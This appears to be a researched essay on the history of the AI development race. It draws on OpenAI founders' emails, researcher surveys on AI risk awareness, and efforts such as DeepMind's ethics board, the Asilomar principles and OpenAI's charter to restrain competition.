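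Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any company, but it was competing with DeepMind for staff from the day it launched. That day, 11 December, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's staff the next day. He asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the following day OpenAI, which had not yet published any research, added $100,000 to each founding salary of $175,000.

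### 2016: how open to be

In OpenAI's first weeks, its founders told interviewers that they would share their work. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might be "actually very dangerous". The sender's name was blacked out in the first releases, but a trial exhibit identifies him as Hassabis. He linked to a blog post that made the case in detail, and asked Musk for his counter-arguments.

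Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour. He summarised the worry that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and progress at the end is very fast, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He did not dispute this, and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

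OpenAI was partly open about this. In March Brockman drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker, with Musk's approval, saying that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but he left out the part about recruitment. The exchange also shows that the founders had accepted the case against full openness early on. They expected OpenAI to become more secretive as the stakes rose, and it had done so by 2023, when it released GPT-4.

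Musk's fear of DeepMind grew that winter. On 19 February he wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He approved whatever pay was needed to attract the best people.

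Overestimating a competitor is sensible for a business that risks only losing customers, but with a dangerous technology it can produce the race against an imagined rival that Bostrom had described two years earlier. By December 2016 Musk thought OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and he told colleagues at his company Neuralink that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been the wrong move because the "sense of urgency is not as high".

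### 2017: hardware and the fear of one person in control

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers mattered less. He changed his mind over the next year and a half. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that researchers could now run a single experiment across hundreds of processors, so the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later, on 12 July, he sent Musk and Brockman a longer message called "The business of building AGI".

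Sutskever argued that breakthroughs come from experiments that take about a week to run, because slower ones are too hard to keep in mind and improve. Faster computers would therefore put larger models within reach, and with enough hardware, researchers would find the right algorithms. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million a year to run, and he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for AGI. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras.

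OpenAI's leaders expected an expensive contest over computing power well before they published the scaling laws in 2020. They were less good at predicting how AI would advance. In 2017 they favoured self-play, in which programs improve by competing against one another in games, and Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also promised a complete solution by the end of August to the problem of images that fool neural networks, which researchers have still not solved. His forecast of convincing chatbots within three years was much closer, as GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. But in general he expected progress sooner than it came, which would have made the race look more urgent than it was.

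Less than a week after receiving this message, Musk urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate AI, according to Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*. He did not slow his own laboratory in the meantime. On 21 July he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and called it perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at some unspecified date.

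On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk said it was time for the next step. The founders spent the following weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever had one demand they would not give up, an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company. On 13 September Musk wrote to Sutskever that he himself would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

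A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years influence their decisions.

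Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later and stopped funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. OpenAI now cites the email as proof that it put its mission before Musk's demands. That is a fair reading of part of the email, but Brockman's private notes from the same month are less flattering. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asking what would take him to $1 billion.

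Brockman and Altman assured Musk on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, Fortune reports. Brockman wrote in his notes afterwards that if they were "doing b-corp" (running a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In May 2026 he testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). People don't usually write diaries to persuade investors, so the notes are probably a better guide to his thinking in 2017 than the testimony, although they are excerpts that an opponent selected.

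### 2018: money and falling behind

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to greatly expand OpenAI, the AI group at his car company Tesla, or both. Brockman answered that night with a plan for custom chips, a massive data centre, and growth from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

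In the same email, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He compared this attitude to "better red than dead", a Cold War slogan for people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. He evidently understood the danger of a race, but he thought OpenAI could move fast for years and still stop near the end, a hope the company wrote into its charter that April.

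Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla the previous year, gave Musk a more pessimistic assessment the same evening. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting its computers, which Google's parent company could easily afford. He warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, "you might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and its revenue. Musk forwarded the assessment to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, calling it exactly right.

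OpenAI's staff did not want to join Tesla, and Musk resigned from the board on 20 February. Around that time Zilis texted him, urging him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she considered the one action sure to do good. Musk doubted he could do so meaningfully.

OpenAI really was short of money, though its founders disagreed about how much it could raise as a charity. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought it could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large grant-making organisation, had possibly offered more if OpenAI remained a non-profit, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. But on 26 December 2018 Musk wrote that without a dramatic change OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%", and added, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget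 it."

Altman raised the billions elsewhere. He had told Musk nine days earlier that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google, its rival, to Microsoft. On 6 March 2019 he sent Musk the announcement of a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Microsoft first invested that July, and by 2023 it had put in $13 billion, more than Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

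### The argument that someone else will build it

The letters rest on one argument, although nobody sets it out in full. The founders believed that AGI would come whatever any one group did, and that whoever built it first would have enormous power over what followed. They trusted themselves with that power but not the leader at the time, so they concluded that they had to build it first, or at least stay close enough to act as a counterweight.

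The first step treats two claims as one. Altman thought AI could not be stopped for good, but his own choice could still affect when it came. His email suggests that it would, since he thought that about 50 researchers mattered and that he could hire many of them. If so few people were so important, what they worked on would affect the pace. He could, for example, have hired them to study safety and left Google short of staff. In the letters released so far, the founders also never suggest asking Hassabis to slow down in step with them.

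The second step depends on how quickly a leader could turn AGI into lasting control. The founders seem to have largely assumed that this could happen quickly. That remains unproven, since there is no agreement that AGI exists yet, and the narrow leads of the past few years are some evidence against it.

OpenAI's founders gave two main reasons for distrusting DeepMind, then the leader in the field. The weak one was Musk's claim that Hassabis had a philosophy of one mind ruling the world. The letters contain little evidence for this, and the only email from Hassabis among them is a warning about safety. DeepMind's founders had also sought independent oversight of any AGI they built. The stronger reason was that no single person or company should control AGI, however well-meaning. This applies equally to OpenAI, as Sutskever and Brockman recognised when they used the same argument against Musk.

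In OpenAI's second year, its founders' own doubts contradicted the claim that "we" can be trusted. By September 2017, two of the four leading founders did not trust the third with control, had doubts about the fourth, and admitted that money had affected their own judgment.

A little arithmetic shows how much the conclusion demands even if all this is granted. Suppose that Google would build AGI alone if nobody entered the race. Entering then reduces the risk of disaster only if

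p × (G − N) > h,

where p is the newcomer's chance of winning, G and N are the risks of disaster if Google or the newcomer wins, and h is the extra risk from haste, whoever wins. Take some invented figures. If Google's risk is 20 per cent, the newcomer's is 10 per cent and the newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of winning, entry reduces the overall risk from 20 to 17 per cent. If haste then adds five points, the risk becomes 22 per cent, and the newcomer should have stayed out.

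By Musk's estimates, p is very small. In February 2018 he thought that even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, and by December he rated OpenAI's prospects at zero unless it changed. The obvious remedy was more money and hardware, which raises p but very likely raises h as well. The open publication that Karpathy warned about also adds to h. The formula omits one possible benefit, which is that a strong second laboratory might restrain Google without winning. But it would have to follow close behind, and a close follower makes the leader afraid to spend time on safety.

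Several parties can follow this reasoning in good faith at the same time, without being reckless or greedy, if each is a little too confident in itself. Suppose two laboratories each put their own risk at 10 per cent and the other's at 20, while the true figure for both is 15. Each concludes that it must enter. Because the true figures are equal, it is no safer for one to win than the other, and both laboratories have added the risk from haste. Each also sees the other hiring staff and buying chips, and takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

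Musk reasoned this way about Google in 2015. He founded xAI in 2023 after coming to distrust OpenAI, as Anthropic's founders had before him. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* reports that Musk now says founding OpenAI helped speed up the race.

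## How many people and institutions knew of the concern

OpenAI's founders had read about the danger of a race before they joined it, so they did not act out of ignorance. Ignorance could explain why so few other people objected, because engineers would need to know about the danger before refusing to take part, and ministers would need to know about it before regulating the race.

How many people knew of the concern depends on what counts as knowing. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* has met the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, but fewer people took it seriously. Fewer still knew the racing argument, that fear of rivals would push developers to cut precautions, and only a tiny number worked on any of this for a living. When people say that everybody knew, or that nobody did, they are usually thinking of the largest or the smallest of these groups.

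### What AI researchers thought, 2016 to 2022

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers in May and June 2016 who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people invited, 352 (21 per cent) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to answer. Those who replied were somewhat more junior than those who did not, averaging about 2,700 citations each against 4,500.

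The respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Just under half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

Grace and colleagues also showed some of the researchers they surveyed an argument by Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had called for early research. Russell argues that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal will protect itself and gather resources to achieve it. About 39 per cent thought this an important problem or among the most important in the field, and another 31 per cent thought it moderately important. But 63 per cent considered it less valuable to work on now than other problems. Someone who expected the danger in 2061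 could consistently hold both views, and the typical researcher of the time was probably closer to this position than to alarm or dismissal.

Respondents gave these answers after reading a summary of the argument, so the answers are better evidence of what they thought of it than of whether they had met it before. On prior familiarity, Grace and colleagues asked only how much respondents had thought about when such machines would arrive. Six per cent said very little, 27 per cent a little, and the rest at least a moderate amount.

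Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring familiarity. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 authors from the same conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Only 3 per cent said they were "not familiar at all" with AI safety, while 15 per cent said they were very familiar. But they defined safety broadly enough to include making a program robust to unusual inputs, which many engineers do without thinking about extinction.

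Interviews with researchers suggest that the number who knew of the concern depends heavily on how it is defined. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from people with papers at the same two conferences. Gates found that most had not thought much about the next fifty years or heard of AI alignment. So nearly everyone in the field recognised the word "safety", but most had apparently not heard of the problem that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, at least under its usual name.

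In the 2019 survey, 68 per cent of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. Some of the increase since 2016 could have come from the broader definition, but the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 wording and got 69 per cent, which suggests a real change. AI Impacts, a small research group led by Katja Grace, ran the survey between June and August 2022. It wrote to about 4,271 authors and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent.

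The median chance of an extremely bad outcome in 2022 was again 5 per cent. AI Impacts notes a median of 2 per cent for a similar question in the forecasting half of Zhang's 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Answers varied widely in 2022, when 48 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance and 25 per cent gave it no chance. The share who thought Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field had risen to 58 per cent.

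The exact probabilities are not very reliable. AI Impacts asked one random set of respondents how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median was 5 per cent. It asked another set about the same outcome arising specifically from a failure to control AI. That is less likely by definition, yet the median was 10 per cent. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in a later edition of the survey and regretted it, said that it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. Both points seem right, since a researcher who answers "5 per cent" probably hasn't calculated the figure but does put the risk above zero.

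Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced ChatGPT, gave similar answers. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed them in May and June 2022. It analysed 327 responses from people with at least two recent papers at the field's conferences, about 5 per cent of the 6,323 who qualified. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder wording. Americans were heavily over-represented, and more than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

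Michael and colleagues also asked whether larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed, although on average they had guessed that 47 per cent would. A person could reject such a strong statement and still expect a system like ChatGPT. Even so, about six months before the race became public, most language researchers rejected a strong form of the bet that the leading companies were making, and 72 per cent thought the field focused too much on scale. Many of them could believe that AI was dangerous in principle without expecting anyone to build a dangerous system soon.

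### Questions about competition

Of the five main surveys taken between 2016 and 2022, only Zhang's included a direct question about competition. Zhang and colleagues gave each respondent five issues drawn at random from a list of 13 and asked how important it was, over the next ten years, for technology companies and governments to manage each one carefully. "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" came last, with a score of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, while most of the other issues scored around 2.5. Since each person saw five issues, only about 200 people can have rated this one (524 × 5/13).

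The American public, answering a similar question in 2018, gave the same issue 2.5. Researchers who took their first degree in China gave it 2.3, and those who studied in Europe gave it 1.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the low score, because a researcher could believe in the risk but doubt that companies and governments would reduce it by "managing" it. That is possible, but the same respondents had no such difficulty with cyber attacks or treaties on autonomous weapons.

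The question was also about countries, not companies. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to develop advanced AI in the public interest, they rated OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft above most other technology companies. So in 2019, the researchers best placed to object to a race had more trust in the companies that would lead it than in most of the alternatives.

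Michael and colleagues asked a related question, whether private firms had too much influence over the field. About 74 per cent of respondents said yes, including 58 per cent of those working in industry. Their answers measure unease about corporate power rather than concern about a race, because a firm can have too much influence without having any rivals.

Even specialists in AI risk did not address the question directly. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at the leading safety and governance organisations. They received 75 replies (56 per cent) and published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100 per cent among five explanations and "other". The five were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and three that involved AI systems pursuing the wrong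 goals. The median was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five and 20 per cent for "other". Respondents rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Racing could have contributed to any of the five, so the results don't indicate how important specialists thought it was. They show that the specialists disagreed about what they were trying to prevent, so an official who consulted several of them in 2020 might have heard several different priorities.

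The median respondent to AI Impacts' survey thought that half as much funding over the previous decade would have led to 35 per cent less progress in AI, and that half as many researchers would have led to 25 per cent less. These are guesses, but they suggest that researchers did not regard the field's pace as fixed.

### Signatures

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. Two years later the institute published 23 principles drawn up at a conference at Asilomar in California. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles received 5,720 signatures, including 1,797 from people who described themselves as AI or robotics researchers.

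A signature proves only that someone was willing to be associated with a text. The 2015 letter did not warn of a race, and it was mild enough that an engineer who wanted more reliable software could sign it without worrying about AGI. The Asilomar principles did include the point about corner-cutting, but someone who liked most of the list might have skimmed that line. Yann LeCun signed the principles, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites him as an example of an expert who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero.

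For the racing argument, however, the Asilomar list is about the best public count available. Everyone on it had at least been shown a one-sentence version of the argument. The list includes Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Sutskever, so it is hard for any of the companies they led to claim that nobody had mentioned it.

### Headcounts and money

Estimates of the number of people working full time on technical AI safety were about 30 for 2017, 50 for 2020 and fewer than 100 for 2021. A more careful count in late 2022, made organisation by organisation, gave 277, with a range of 99 to 558. It also included 86 people working on policy, governance and similar subjects (41 to 203), for a total of 363 (140 to 761). Critics of the count thought some of the policy institutes did little work on safety, and one critic put the non-technical figure closer to 55.

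Estimates for earlier years are less reliable. In 2025 the same person revised the count and estimated that there were more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, compared with fewer than 50 in the earlier version. The new figure was higher partly because the count covered more organisations, and partly because it assumed that each had employed its present number of staff every year since it was founded. Someone who was in the field in 2015 objected that at most 30 people were doing such work then.

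In 2022, about 55 of the 277 technical researchers on the problem, or a fifth, worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which were all in the race. Their jobs gave them access to the best models and perhaps some influence over how their employers used those models, but campaigning publicly against the race would have meant opposing their own employers.

One common estimate is that over 100,000 people were working to make AI more capable, about 275 for each person working on safety. Many of those 100,000 applied existing methods rather than advancing them, so the ratio at the frontier was lower.

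Spending was similarly lopsided. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI. DeepMind alone spent about £780 million that year, or roughly $1 billion. Most of the $50 million came from a few donors. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, and a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz later became the largest funder. In 2017 the foundation also granted $30 million to OpenAI, one of the competitors in the race, in the hope of influencing how the laboratory handled safety.

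### An estimate of each group

No one has measured all four groups directly, so the estimates below, for the end of 2021, are rough. They are based on a figure of 100,000 AI researchers worldwide. If there were only 50,000, the first two estimates would be half as large.

An estimated 67,000 to 97,000 researchers **had come across the idea**. In 2016, 67 per cent of survey respondents had thought at least a moderate amount about the arrival of human-level machines, and in 2019, 97 per cent had some familiarity with AI safety. People who publish at the top conferences probably hear more of these discussions than other researchers do, so the low end could be about 50,000. The general public would add many millions.

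If the 39 per cent of respondents who called Russell's problem important in 2016 were typical, 39,000 people took it seriously. Only 21 per cent of those invited responded, so if everyone else was unconcerned, the share falls to about 8 per cent, or 8,000 people. The 2022 survey gives nearly the same minimum, since 48 per cent of a 17 per cent response is also about 8 per cent. The true number is probably well above this minimum, because busy people also ignore surveys on subjects they care about.

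**Knew the racing argument.** The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a leading cause, had about 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021. Suppose that half of them could have explained the argument, along with a quarter of the 1,797 researchers who signed the Asilomar principles. That makes about 1,500 people (1,000 + 450). Counting all of those members and all the signatories, including those who weren't researchers, gives 7,720, and people who had met the argument elsewhere might bring the total to 10,000. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, so many more people may have read Bostrom's pages on races and forgotten them. This is the weakest of the estimates, because the fractions are guesses.

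About 284 people were working on the concern at the end of 2021, with a range of 109 to 595. This estimate comes from dividing the 2022 total of 363 by 1.28, since the technical side of the field had been growing by about 28 per cent a year. Far fewer people studied competition itself. The same division reduces the 86 non-technical workers in 2022 to 67, and if between a quarter and a half of them studied competition, that is 17 to 34 people. Applying those fractions to the ends of the range for non-technical workers widens the estimate to between 8 and 79.

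| Group, end of 2021 | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who had met the idea | 50,000 to 97,000 | Moderate |
| AI researchers who took it seriously | 8,000 to 39,000 | Moderate |
| People who knew the racing argument | 1,500 to 10,000 | Low |
| People working on AI risk full time | 100 to 600 | Fairly high |
| Those of them studying competition | 8 to 80 | Low |

The largest proportional drop is at the bottom of the table, between people who knew the racing argument and people who studied it. A few thousand people could have described the problem, but those looking for a solution would have fit in a lecture room. Unlike in some disasters, the warning did reach the people in charge.

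### Laboratories that had it in writing

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said in a 2011 online interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". OpenAI was the most explicit about competition, writing in its April 2018 charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all working with OpenAI, argued in a paper that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety and that cooperation between them might help. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI while it was adopting these positions.

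The larger companies wrote about safety in more general terms. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to build and test systems for safety but did not mention rivals, and Microsoft listed reliability and safety among its own. Some of their staff certainly knew the racing argument, since Google owned DeepMind. But a manager who read only the official principles would not have learned that haste was a particular danger.

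### Governments that had it in writing

The American government had considered the long-term danger by 2016 but gave it little weight. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published that October, accepted the view that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, though it recommended that officials watch for milestones. This was a fair reading of expert opinion, as a survey by Grace and colleagues that spring confirms.

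In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition but did not treat that competition as a source of danger in itself. It told officials to prepare for the technology's risks, including lost jobs, invasions of privacy and problems for international relations, and to keep AI safe and controllable.

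The United States Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commissioners warned in their final report, in March 2021, that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era. They recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and staying at least two generations ahead of China in making chips. They also gave serious attention to testing and wanted China and Russia to promise that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but half the report is titled "Winning the Technology Competition".

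Britain's government went further than either in acknowledging the danger. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. The same document set out a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower".

Telling more governments about the race would therefore not necessarily have slowed it. The American and Chinese governments knew they were competing over AI, and both took this as a reason to spend more. An official who knows about the competition but not the case against haste has a reason to hurry. That case was in print by 2018, but in academic papers, and the few dozen people who studied it had much less access to ministers than the companies did.

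## Who tried to prevent or restrain the race

Before 2022, most of the people who tried to restrain the race ran, worked in or funded AI laboratories. They usually wanted a say in how a laboratory finished building its technology or used it, and very few asked anyone to build less of it.

### DeepMind's bargain with Google

DeepMind's founders made the first attempt when they sold the company in January 2014. They asked Google to keep their technology out of weapons and to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee it. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later said that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that the founders chose it partly because of the board. The Guardian quoted him in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* three years after the sale, when DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or what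 it discussed.

DeepMind's founders wanted a board that could overrule Google. Hodson reported in a 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*, that both sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement giving the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created. Hodson relied on one unnamed source for this, so the agreement may have been weaker than it sounds.

Outsiders saw little of the board's work. Musk hosted one of its meetings at his rocket company, SpaceX, in August 2015, four months before he and Altman announced a competing laboratory. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board's main purpose so far was to educate its members. DeepMind was more open about a separate panel for its health projects. Members of that panel were unpaid and free to speak publicly. It closed after Google took over DeepMind's health team in late 2018.

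Meanwhile DeepMind's founders asked for more independence, through a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had ended without one, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google's parent company covered its losses, which were £282 million in 2017 alone. Its main leverage was the loyalty of its researchers, who might have left if Hassabis had.

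The condition about weapons did not hold either. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee says that Hassabis passed their proposal to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Google later signed a Pentagon contract that, according to the former employee, had no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

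### Hassabis's plan for a slower path

Hassabis had hoped to build AGI slowly. He described his ideal in a 2026 interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. The best scientists would work together on the last stages "in a kind of CERN-like effort", making sure they understood each step. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly. He thought this might take "a decade or even two decades longer". In the meantime, laboratories would release narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The public could then have new medicines long before AGI, which answers the common objection that delay harms sick people.

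According to Financial Express, he says this did not happen mainly because events surprised everyone. Researchers had expected to need up to three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language and abstract ideas, but the transformer and reinforcement learning (training by reward) were enough. DeepMind had systems equivalent to ChatGPT at the time, but its researchers knew the flaws so well that they did not realise the public would find such a system useful anyway. ChatGPT's success then started a "ferocious" commercial race, and rivalry between America and China added to the pressure.

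This explains when the plan failed better than why it failed. One popular product ended the plan, so it had depended on nobody releasing one. DeepMind had known since 2015 that OpenAI wanted to reach AGI too, and Hassabis had no way to make other laboratories follow the plan. Countries share CERN partly because none of them wants to pay for its machines alone and partly because nobody can sell a newly discovered particle. In 2020, by contrast, a single company could pay for GPT-3 and sell access to it.

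He seems to have intended the joint effort for the last stage of AGI development. Early in 2022 he said on DeepMind's podcast that in a grey zone shortly before AGI, it might be right to pause and bring in leading mathematicians to study the systems. According to a listener's notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, he said in a later interview that he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years. Saving restraint for the last stage makes sense if developers can tell when it has begun, but they may be least willing to stop when AGI looks closest.

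Hassabis has since described the problem as largely beyond one company's control. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling DeepMind "only one actor" alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He does see advantages in how things turned out, since people can get used to AI gradually and millions of users find faults that testers miss.

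In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, saying he wanted time for the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs it, told staff they must work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote that the company had to "accelerate all this work".

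### Meetings and shared principles

The Future of Life Institute tried to influence the whole field at once. In January 2015 it brought academics, laboratory leaders and people worried about superintelligence to a private conference in Puerto Rico. The organisers succeeded in making safety research respectable and getting it funded, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The meeting led to the open letter on robust and beneficial AI and to Musk's $10 million for research, of which the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams that summer.

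At Asilomar two years later, the institute came closer to addressing competition. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, including one titled "Race Avoidance": "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

A shared principle can work if people notice when someone breaks it and think less of them. But in 2017 the field had no agreed safety standards, so nobody could show that a company had cut corners on them. The principle also let companies go as fast as they liked if they tested properly. The 90 per cent rule probably encouraged such mild wording, since a firm commitment would have given more people a reason to object.

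In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined what would make companies cooperate. They described safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each may gain by being slightly less careful than the rest. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain from each other's success and all suffer from a failure. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself.

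They recommended correcting exaggerated beliefs about the race, working together on safety research, opening development to outside oversight and rewarding companies that met high standards. The Partnership on AI was already suited to some of this work. DeepMind had helped to found it in 2016 with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined the next year, but it had no power over its members. In June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller companies, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint advice on releasing language models safely, a modest step towards what Askell and her two co-authors had proposed. Neither Google nor Anthropic co-wrote the advice, and Askell had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic.

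### OpenAI's charter and the seat on its board

OpenAI made a more specific promise in its charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a follower drops out, the leader has less reason to hurry and may gain staff and computers for safety work. None of OpenAI's main rivals promised anything similar.

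But OpenAI left all the important judgments to itself, including whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. Suppose OpenAI and a rival are level, and OpenAI thinks each has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. The rival's chance is better than even, but OpenAI has no reason to think the rival will get there first, so it can keep competing. The promise constrains OpenAI most when it has already clearly lost, and least when two laboratories are close together, which is when haste is most dangerous.

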